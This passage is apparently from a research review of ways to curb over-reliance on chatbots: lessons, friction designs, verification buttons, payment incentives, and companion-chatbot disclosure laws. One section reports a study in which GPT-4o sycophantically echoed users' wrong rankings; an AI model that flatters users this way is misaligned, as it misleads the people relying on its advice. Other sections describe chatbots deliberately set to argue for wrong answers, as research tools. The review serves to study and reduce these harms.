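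This caution probably lowered their scores. After a student rejected an answer, the researchers removed it from the multiple-choice options, so anyone who rejected a right answer was bound to get the puzzle wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer didn't help much. Across both groups, students then solved the puzzle in 22 of 69 such cases, or 32 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. If that rate applied to both groups, the taught students solved about 3.2 of the eight puzzles and the others about 3.8.

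A study of 36 people can't prove much, however. The drop in right answers accepted was statistically significant, but the drop in wrong answers accepted was not. By a rough calculation, the lesson's effect on discernment could range from a loss of 36 points to a gain of 15. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds but seem to have had no similar rule for the control group, so the remaining taught students may have been more diligent than the control group to begin with.

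The test also gave students little chance to use what they had read. The lesson advised them to ask ChatGPT the same question several times and to have it explain its reasoning, but the test used screenshots, so they could do neither. The students may also have already known about the dangers, since those who read the lesson reported learning hardly more about ChatGPT's limitations than those who didn't.

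A short text can work. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, though with a different AI system.

### Two hours of practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with 116 pupils, most aged 13 to 15, at a French school. The workshop explained how chatbots produce text and why they make mistakes. Pupils also worked in small groups, where they received a goal and a prompt (the instruction a user types), predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, and then improved it or asked the chatbot a follow-up question.

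Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help, none of which had come up in the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Nobody told the pupils that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a good suggested prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Used a poor suggested prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
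| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

In this study, the workshop made pupils more cautious mostly about poor prompts. Pupils used good prompts more often than poor ones, by 23 points after the workshop and 12.5 points without it, although the difference between those gaps was not statistically significant. Workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. When pupils without the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their work tended to get worse, but workshop pupils could do this without losing marks. They had apparently learned what a prompt needs to contain, as well as to be suspicious of the prompts they were given.

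The evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would provide, because the school's timetable decided which classes attended and the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. The statistical tests also did not account for the fact that classmates tend to be similar, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less keen than the rest, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was.

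To protect the pupils' privacy, Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations, so the figures on prompts and follow-up questions come from what pupils entered in an online form as they worked. Pupils who had just learned to ask follow-up questions may have been more likely to report them. The scores don't have this problem, but they differed by only about one point. The study also didn't measure whether pupils checked answers against other sources.

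Pupils' opinions of AI, including how reliable they thought it was and how well they felt they knew its limits, barely changed after the workshop. These ratings also had almost no correlation with the pupils' scores (0.01), so a survey alone would have missed any effect the workshop had.

### Which health questions to ask

The largest trial of a lesson measured only what people said they would do. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to three groups and analyzed answers from 592 of them. One group watched an animation of 3 minutes and 40 seconds about asking ChatGPT health questions, another viewed seven images with the same content, and the third viewed an infographic on healthy eating.

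Everyone then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). Some were general, such as what gout is, and others called for a clinician's judgment, such as whether an uncle with gout should take corticosteroids.

| | Knowledge of ChatGPT, out of 5 | Would ask lower-risk questions | Would ask higher-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
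| Images | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Healthy eating | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

The lesson made people more selective in using ChatGPT without putting them off it altogether. The Estonian lesson took at least as long but didn't make students more selective. This lesson may have succeeded because it told people which questions to avoid, whereas the Estonian students had to spot errors in answers to puzzles they found hard.

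However, intentions are easier to change than behavior, as Ayre and colleagues acknowledge. The animation raised knowledge by about 0.8 and lowered the intention to ask risky questions by about 0.7 (both converted to Cohen's d). If behavior changed as much relative to intention as it did in the experiments Webb and Sheeran pooled, the effect on what people actually ask would be about 0.4. Even that may be optimistic, because participants gave their ratings right after the lesson, when they could easily tell which answers fit it, and the animation group couldn't leave the page until the video finished. Someone worried about a symptom at night, with no doctor available, may decide differently.

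Avoiding asking a chatbot a question also helps only if the person then asks someone better. The researchers wrote the lesson's main messages by May 2024, and chatbots have improved greatly since. If nobody updates the list of questions to avoid, people who remember it could eventually rely on chatbots too little.

### Training against sycophancy

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied whether training can help users get more independent advice from a chatbot. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by importance for survival in imaginary emergencies. They made a first ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o, and then made a final one, twice before the training and twice after.

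All 60 participants watched a video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. Then 28 of them watched a second video with general tips on writing prompts, while the other 32 watched one that taught them to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

The chatbot often repeated users' mistakes. The more wrong items people put in their first ranking, the more wrong items the chatbot recommended, and people whose mistakes it repeated had worse final rankings. After the special training, the odds that it put a user's wrong item in exactly the same position were about three-quarters lower than after the general tips (odds ratio 0.26, interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it recommended users' wrong items just as often, and users' final decisions did not improve.

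The trial didn't test whether warning people about sycophancy helps, because both groups got that warning. It tested only the extra advice on prompts. Koyuturk and colleagues have not yet analyzed which tips participants used, so the training may have failed because people didn't follow it or because following it wasn't enough. The second explanation is plausible because a person who wants to discuss their ranking has to tell the chatbot what it is, and GPT-4o then tends to build on it, however politely or critically they ask.

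### A course for educators

In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 87 educators in higher education who took an online course designed to last nine weeks, at about four hours a week. One assignment was to build a chatbot for their own work, such as one to tutor students or answer questions about a syllabus. The educators built 214 chatbots, and the researchers analyzed 17,407 messages that the educators, their colleagues and the eventual users exchanged with these chatbots over about a year and a half.

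The course taught educators to recognize AI's limitations and evaluate its answers, but they applied these lessons unevenly. Of the 187 chatbots with instructions that an educator had written, 71 percent had some instruction about limitations, but only 10 percent had one about made-up information. Educators tried out 83 percent of all the chatbots at least once and repeatedly tested and improved only 14 percent.

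Their tests also reflected how they hoped people would use the chatbots. They had tried 91 percent of the routine uses that later came up, but only 6 of the 23 kinds of misuse, such as getting the chatbot to write an assignment. In 92 percent of the cases where a chatbot failed by giving students the answer, its instructions already forbade this. The educators who wrote those instructions knew about the risk, but most had never checked whether the chatbot would follow them.

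These educators showed a knowledge-behavior gap despite having far more training than most chatbot users get. But the study had no control group and no test before the course, so the effect of the course is unknown. Without the course, they might have tested even less. The benefit of more testing is also unclear, since chatbots that their makers had tested more did not fail less often. Only 36 chatbots reached users, too few to settle the question.

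The course taught educators to give a chatbot a role, some context and a sequence of steps, and a template with blanks prompted them to do so. Between 87 and 90 percent of the chatbots had each of these. The course also taught educators to include worked examples and to tell the chatbot to reason step by step, but the template had no blanks for these. Only 31 percent of the chatbots had examples, and 2 percent had an instruction to reason step by step. The techniques may also differ in usefulness, but the contrast suggests that people are much more likely to apply a lesson when the tool they are using prompts them to.

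### Errors people see for themselves

A lesson tells people about errors that regular users can discover on their own. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times, depending on the participant's group. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool, and would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

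| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the tool's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is the tool's success rate times 50 cents. People learned from the failures, but less than they could have. Bids fell by 6 cents, when the tool's record would have justified a fall of 20. All the bids may have been low because participants had to write their own prompts and doubted they could do it well. But if such doubts had cut every bid by 40 percent, enough to explain the first group's 27 cents, the third group would have bid 15 cents instead of 21.

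People who saw failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those who saw failures on hard ones. The difference was not significant, although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more.

Seeing errors in this way also requires someone to point them out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had American undergraduates answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and for a wrong answer with others. A random half of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the chatbot argued against a correct answer that the student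 had given with great confidence. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| The chatbot's first four answers | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |
| All right | 67% | 38% |

Four bad conversations did not significantly protect students who never learned the correct answers (48 versus 38 percent), but students who did learn them became much harder to mislead. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students on average rated an always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often than one that had been right, but both chatbots changed their minds equally often. This is another knowledge-behavior gap.

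The instructions in that experiment included something close to a general notice, telling students that the advisor "may not always be correct" and asking them to think critically. Even so, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row changed 89 percent of students' answers to a question they were unsure about. The instructions clearly weren't enough, though the experiment can't show whether they helped, because every student got them.

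The second row of the table shows that when students learned the chatbot had been right four times, its success rate at persuading them of a false answer rose from 38 to 67 percent. Students learned from the feedback how reliable the chatbot was, but they still couldn't tell which of its answers to doubt. Ordinary chatbots are right far more often than they are wrong, so people will mostly learn from experience to trust them. This is reasonable, but it makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

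Students' knowledge of the subject did help with that. When the chatbot disagreed with them in the first conversation, about a question they had answered confidently, it changed their minds 84 percent of the time if it was right and 57 percent of the time if it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, it was no less persuasive when it argued for a false answer. The Estonian students, who rarely solved a puzzle after rejecting ChatGPT's answer, may similarly have needed to know more math rather than more facts about ChatGPT.

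Neither experiment settles whether people learn more from experiencing errors than from being told about them, because neither had a group that was only told. Anthis and colleagues showed everyone the tool's failures and also gave them a summary. Perhaps a sentence such as "this chatbot got the last four questions wrong" would have worked as well as having the four conversations. It is much more specific than a notice that chatbots can make mistakes.

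Teachers can show pupils chatbot errors without waiting for them to happen. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool that plants them. Pupils write instructions for their own chatbot, and when the instructions are vague or contradictory, the tool secretly replaces a reply with one that sounds just as good but is wrong. One drawback is that the errors stop once the instructions improve, so pupils might conclude that a well-instructed chatbot doesn't make mistakes.

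### Practice, length and delay

| Lesson | Length | Practice | When the test came | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian text | 4 minutes | None | Immediately | Accepting right and wrong answers |
| French workshop | 2 hours | In small groups | 2 days later | Prompts, follow-up questions and scores |
| Australian animation | Under 4 minutes | None | Immediately | Intentions |
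| Training against sycophancy | Two videos | None during the videos | In the next tasks | Conversations and final decisions |
| Course for educators | About 36 hours | Building a chatbot | During and after the course | Instructions and messages |

The workshop has the strongest evidence of improving how people use a chatbot. Of the lessons tested against a comparison group, it was also the only one that included practice, so practice is a plausible reason it worked. Some evidence from elsewhere also suggests that practice helps. Employees who had to answer questions about phishing did better later than those who only had to scroll through tips, and the people who played the part of an AI model became harder to persuade. But the workshop was also much longer than the other lessons in controlled studies, so its length may have mattered as much as the practice.

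Making a lesson longer isn't enough, since the educators' course was many times longer and most of them still didn't test their chatbots thoroughly. A short lesson can also work, at least for changing intentions. The Australian animation had a large effect in under four minutes, probably because it gave easy advice about which kinds of questions to ask and which to avoid. Recognizing a false answer is harder, and there is less reason to expect a short text to teach it.

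The short lessons were also tested under favorable conditions, because people used what they had learned within minutes, which they usually wouldn't in real life. The workshop's effect lasted at least two days, but no controlled study here tested people a month or more later, and what employees learn from security courses fades within months. A school that adopts such a workshop could cheaply find out whether the effect lasts. It could give the workshop to a randomly chosen half of its classes in the autumn and to the rest in the spring, and test everyone with right and wrong chatbot answers just before the spring workshops.

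## Chatbot designs that make users think or check

A lesson only helps people who remember it when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. Designers can instead prompt users to think or check at that moment, for example by holding back the answer until the user has tried the question, or by placing a button beside the answer for checking it.

Holding back the answer is a form of cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses interrupt a doctor who may be settling on a diagnosis too quickly. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which such interruptions improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common errors of judgment did.

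### Deciding before the AI does

Buçinca and colleagues tested the method on AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and what to use instead. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested removing a harmless ingredient rather than the one highest in carbohydrates.

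Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate it would cut and how similar the flavors were. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the photograph. The three designs had similar effects, so the table combines them.

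| Choosing the ingredient to replace | AI advice at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, though people still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. It made no real difference to accuracy over all the meals, so people must also have rejected more of the good advice. By a rough calculation from these averages, they accepted about 67 percent of right suggestions, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the advice at once. Discernment, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong suggestions, therefore rose from about 8 percentage points to 19. When the choice of replacement was also counted, over-reliance fell only from 30 to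 26 percent, which was not statistically significant.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Their evidence is mainly that people who trusted the system more, or wanted to use it more often, did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation may arise because people disliked having to think, but people who like an AI may also follow it more under any design. On average, people rated their wish to use the system often at 3.6 out of 5 with forcing and 3.8 without it. This difference was not significant, but people did find the forcing designs more complex.

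Forcing also helped mainly people who enjoy hard thinking. Their share of fully correct decisions when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 percent. Among everyone else, it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could easily be chance.

### Three changes to a chatbot's advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, tested this kind of design on advice written by the language model GPT-4o. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to count by eye the beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, read the advice, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

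A control group got only the advice. A second group also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. The last group got the model's reasoning without its answer, which they had to work out for themselves. The results for the logic questions cover only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

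| Advice on the logic questions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 38% | 48% | 14 points |
| Without the answer | 37% | 42% | 21 points |

The disclaimer, the simplest change, did best, which is surprising given the weak record of general notices. It was the only change that significantly improved the researchers' measure, a ratio of good to bad reliance. But this result comes from just two questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the bean jars. None of the changes in under-reliance was significant, and neither were the differences in final accuracy between the groups. Participants also saw the disclaimer at most four times, too few for much habituation. They all had to answer before seeing any advice, which is itself a form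 of cognitive forcing. The disclaimer might help less on an ordinary chatbot, where people read the answer first.

The bean-jar experiment shows how forcing users to think can go wrong. Leaving out the model's final number reduced over-reliance from 85 to 57 percent, counting any movement toward the advice as reliance, but raised under-reliance from 9 to 33 percent. People had to do a short sum to get the model's estimate, and some apparently didn't bother, whether the estimate was good or bad.

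Highlighting had a different weakness, because the red words weren't necessarily the mistaken ones. A model can give a word in a true sentence a low probability because a synonym would also fit, and give every word in a false sentence a high one. Participants rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain advice, and the other two versions as less helpful too.

### Six obstacles in a writing task

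*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) shows the drawbacks of friction most clearly. Chen and Gero asked 24 people to write short paragraphs on subjects such as nuclear power, once alone, once with an ordinary chatbot, and once with each of six chatbots that put an obstacle in every exchange. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

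| Condition | Sense of ownership, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.0 |
| Hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.0 |
| Draft a reply before the chatbot does | 3.0 |
| Reply visible for 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 |
| One sentence per reply | 3.4 |
| Prompt of at least 20 words, reply half as long | 3.9 |
| Chatbot only asks questions | 4.3 |
| No chatbot | 4.7 |

People also remembered their writing better with most of the obstacles. In a later test, they recalled 38 percent of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot, 78 percent with the one that only asked questions, and 88 percent when they had written alone.

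All six obstacles increased people's workload and frustration. A paragraph took an average of 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, 6.1 with the one that asked questions and 6.6 with the one that required long prompts. Writing without any AI was faster, on average, than writing with any of the six. The extra time may be worthwhile for a student who wants to learn, but not for someone who uses a chatbot to save time.

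Participants adapted, sometimes in ways a designer would want. When each reply was limited to one sentence, they broke the task into steps, asking for a thesis, then a claim, then evidence, and sent about six prompts instead of two. When they had to draft something first, they often gave the chatbot their own position to build on. When the reply kept disappearing, they asked for shorter replies or gave up on the chatbot and wrote the paragraph themselves.

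Others worked around the minimum prompt length. One person typed long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. One complained about having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words."

Being asked questions helped people who hadn't decided what to argue, but it annoyed a participant who had decided and only wanted supporting facts. Chen and Gero's experiment is better evidence about the drawbacks of such designs than about safety, because the tasks needed no outside facts and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone caught an error.

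### Who uses a tool for checking

A button for checking an answer adds less friction, or none if people can ignore it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested such buttons on 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had either an optional or a compulsory button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. The rest had neither the icon nor a button.

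Among people who had a choice, nearly half checked. Trust in the assistant fell only among people who clicked a button, and the icon alone did not lower it.

For the optional button, that difference could arise even if checking had no effect. Suppose half of all users are skeptics, who rate their trust at 3 out of 7, and half are believers, who rate it at 5. If only the skeptics click, trust will be two points lower among those who checked, even though everyone would have given the same ratings without the button. A fair test compares everyone who had the button with everyone who didn't. The compulsory button makes this easier because everyone who has it must click it. But because the assistant was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether the tool improves discernment.

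People who check don't always learn the truth, either. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could use a search button below the answer or any other source. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended more on habit than on the question. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it.

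Those who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose subjects on which sources conflict and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from search results. For instance, it said elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognize themselves in a mirror. Dolphins had done so five years earlier, but the elephant study became more famous. A person who searched could easily find a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake.

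People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they may have differed in other ways, and two chatbots can make the same error. The experiment shows that people can still rely on wrong answers when a search is one click away. Because everyone had the search button, the experiment can't measure how much it helped. Many people also dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

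### Saying and doing in a trial of older adults

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both what people said they would do and a small piece of their behavior. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering questions about travel and about sleep. Half saw only the answers. The other half also saw labels such as "authoritative source A" and a short panel with a warning that the answer might be incomplete and a recommendation to check it.

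On a seven-point scale, the intention to verify averaged 4.72 with these additions and 4.41 without them (d = 0.50). Everyone could also open a line marked "source information" further down the page. Forty-two percent of the group with the additions did so, compared with 27 percent of the other group.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds ratio for opening the line was 1.76 (confidence interval 0.95 to 3.27). The adjustment matters because 30 percent of the group with the additions had been to college, compared with 14 percent of the other group. The odds ratio converts to a d of about 0.31, roughly three-fifths of the effect on intention. That is close to the ratio Webb and Sheeran found, though the confidence interval includes no effect.

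Opening a line on the same page is also much easier than verifying an answer. It showed people a short, neutral note and didn't send them to an outside source. More than half of the people with the safety additions didn't even open the line.

It is also unclear whether more checking would have helped these participants, since the answers contained no errors. The additions slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, from 5.4 to 5.2 out of 7. Their stated willingness to follow its advice did not change significantly.

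### Why a cheap check can beat an explanation

Many designers have tried to reduce over-reliance by having the AI explain its reasoning, so that users can spot flaws and reject wrong answers. But evaluating an explanation takes effort, sometimes more than solving the problem would. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people instead take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is generally competent, and so become more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong.

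Chatbots make this worse because they can produce fluent arguments for a false answer. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations of factual claims did worse when the explanation was wrong. This is less of a problem when users check an independent source. If a chatbot recommends 15 milliliters of a medicine and the leaflet lists 5, the user can see the conflict without following any argument.

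Making a check faster can also make it worth doing. In the earlier example of an office worker, a two-minute check wasn't worth the 50 cents it cost when the chatbot was wrong 3 percent of the time. A link that opened the source at the right passage might cut the check to 30 seconds, or 12.5 cents. Checking would then be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.8 percent. If people then checked every answer and still caught 80 percent of errors, the number that got through would fall from 30,000 to 6,000 per million answers.

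Marking the doubtful parts of an answer could also save time by showing users what to check. Bo and colleagues cite an information-search experiment in which such highlighting reduced over-reliance. But they asked their own participants not to consult outside sources, so highlighting was of little use to them.

The case for making answers easy to check still rests more on theory than evidence, because none of these experiments directly compared a source link with an explanation. Links also don't help if people don't open them. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot always supplied links to its sources, but these made up only 1 percent of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Links may even do harm by reassuring people. A blog post, *Just Checking* (2025), reports a finding by Li and Aral that people trust AI answers more when the answers include citations, even false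 ones.

In Buçinca and colleagues' study of meals, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, so a glance at the photograph would have shown that one was missing from the list. Most people who saw the advice immediately still followed it. Even when a check is easy, a chatbot may therefore need to require it, for example by having users compare its dose with the leaflet's before they continue.

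### Paying people to be right

If people skip checks because errors have little consequence for them, paying them for accuracy should make them check more. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in three of the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could get an AI's advice, and some earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Everyone could decline to answer.

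| Experiment | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, payment explained once | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Advice on request, reminder at each question | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Advice always displayed, reminder at each question | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

The figures are the percentages of questions people answered correctly. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that the combined figure for people with AI rose from 9 percent without payment to 16 percent with it. Payment clearly helped, but people with AI still did much worse than people without it. Averaged over the three experiments, the gap was 18 percentage points without payment and 13 with it.

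In the two experiments where people chose whether to ask for advice, those who could earn money asked for it less often. They also became a little more willing to admit ignorance, but not nearly enough. In the experiment with advice on request and constant reminders, paid participants with AI declined 8 percent of the questions, compared with 41 percent for those without AI. If those with AI got 16 percent right, they got about 76 percent wrong, for an average loss of 36 cents under the payment rule. The same calculation gives a loss of about 3 cents for people without AI, while anyone who declined every question would have broken even.

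These results don't show how much ordinary chatbots mislead people, because the researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that was almost always wrong about these films. They wanted to be sure that following its answers couldn't be sensible, and the model was also easy to build into their survey. Several leading models they tried all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

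The choice of model also makes the benefit of payment hard to interpret, since participants would become more accurate even by distrusting all such advice without checking it. A better test would mix right and wrong advice. Participants could earn at most 60 cents, so larger payments might have a larger effect.

### What slower answers cost a company

A company may object that users will leave a chatbot that makes them wait, type more or click through a check, and the experiments give this objection some support. Bo and colleagues' participants found the altered advice less helpful, and Chen and Gero's found the obstacles frustrating. But none of these researchers measured whether people switched to another product. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people still preferred AI with forcing to no AI (3.6 against 3.1 out of 5). People might therefore keep using a slower chatbot if there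 were no faster one, but there usually is one.

Designers could reserve friction for questions on which an error could do serious harm. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 200 questions a week and each check takes 20 seconds. Checking every answer would take over an hour a week. If only four of the questions concern matters such as drug doses or legal deadlines, checking those answers would take 80 seconds. Users should also habituate to the check more slowly because they would see it less often.

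Interrupting users based on the subject of their question is technically easier than interrupting them only when an answer is wrong, because software can recognize a question about a dose even when it can't detect the error in the answer. The type of interruption still has to suit the danger. A 30-second wait might do no harm before advice about a contract but would be a bad idea before advice to call an ambulance.

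Some users also want chatbots to make them think during certain tasks. Several of Chen and Gero's participants asked for a chatbot that could switch between questioning them and simply helping. OpenAI has offered something similar since July 2025 in ChatGPT's study mode, which leads users through a problem step by step. An optional mode drives away few customers, but people who see no need for it won't turn it on.

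A rule that applied to every company would remove the fear of losing users to a faster rival, but it would not make users more patient. Carmakers learned this when the seat-belt interlock angered drivers. Limiting the check to a few dangerous subjects would anger users less.

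## Reminders to take a break and that the chatbot is not human

New York and California already require companies to interrupt some conversations with companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship, comfort or romance. A short message must tell users that the chatbot isn't human and, for some users, also suggest a break.

### What the laws require

| Law | Who must get the message | What it must tell them | When |
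|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Users of any chatbot that would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human | The chatbot is artificial | No interval set |
| California's SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human | At least every three hours of continuing conversation |
| New York's companion law | Every user | They are not communicating with a human | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours |

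The California rules come from the California Legislature's *CA SB243* and a California Senate analysis of it, and the New York rule comes from the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025). An earlier version of the California bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required reminders for every user at the start and every three hours, much as New York does. The final law doesn't require them for adults who are unlikely to be misled. It doesn't explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) suggests that cautious companies may want to tell every user that the chatbot is not human.

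New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The law's section on notifications doesn't mention breaks, but the governor's announcement, as Flack Broadcasting published it, lists the reminders under the heading "Interrupt extended use".

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. The law firm Cobalt notes that an amending regulation took effect six days earlier and postponed some of the Act's other deadlines, but not this one.

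Utah also requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). A New York State Senate bill would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. But state rules like these may not last. In December 2025, a federal executive order called for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins.

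### Telling people what they already know

A reminder could help by correcting the false belief that the chatbot is a person, or by interrupting a long session. New York's notice combines wording suited to the first purpose with a schedule suited to the second.

Few users seem to believe that the chatbot is human. Nearly everyone in the British persuasion trial knew they were talking to a chatbot even without a label, and the "not human" banner in the flattery experiment had no detectable effect. Someone who has been misled needs to be told, but a clear message at the start should be enough. Repeating it three hours later helps only those who missed it or forgot.

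Some users hold a different false belief, that the AI is conscious. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm, about half from the users themselves and half from other people. In 57 of them (31 percent), the user believed that the AI was conscious. A person can believe this and still agree that the chatbot isn't human, so the required message doesn't address the belief. The reports can't show how common the belief is, because they include only cases of harm. It also appeared in 46 percent of the reports from other people but only 17 percent of those from users.

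Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker who defends the laws, accepts in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI, but says they begin to react to it as if it were human. He thinks a reminder interrupts their growing emotional attachment. This claim is about feelings rather than knowledge, so it could be true even if the reminder tells users nothing new.

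One trial gives some support to part of this theory. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to the companion chatbot Replika or played word games for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same trial. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. But people who wanted social connection saw it as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with other people.

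If seeing the chatbot as human produces those effects, a reminder might weaken them, but the trial didn't test reminders. The researchers also randomly assigned people to use the chatbot, not to see it as human, so another difference between users could explain the pattern. The effects on users' relationships weren't necessarily harmful either.

### How a reminder could do harm

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, think that the reminders could make some users worse off. Their opinion paper, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

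1. People who seek out a chatbot for conversation already know it isn't human, so a reminder is unlikely to protect them much.
2. Remembering that it is a machine may make them confide more, without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.
3. A lonely person may feel more alone after a reminder that their companion isn't human.
4. A reminder can arrive when the person is already in distress, and add to it.

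Laestadius makes the first point in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, calling it "a mistake to assume" that mandatory reminders will greatly reduce the risks for such users. This point also has the best evidence, since trials have measured what users know and found that disclosure alone changes little.

The claim about confiding that WUWM reports is plausible because a machine can't gossip or be shocked. But people in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, and a reminder that lowered trust might make them confide less. People could also distrust a chatbot's advice and still find the chatbot easy to talk to. Settling this would require an experiment that measures what people disclose after a reminder.

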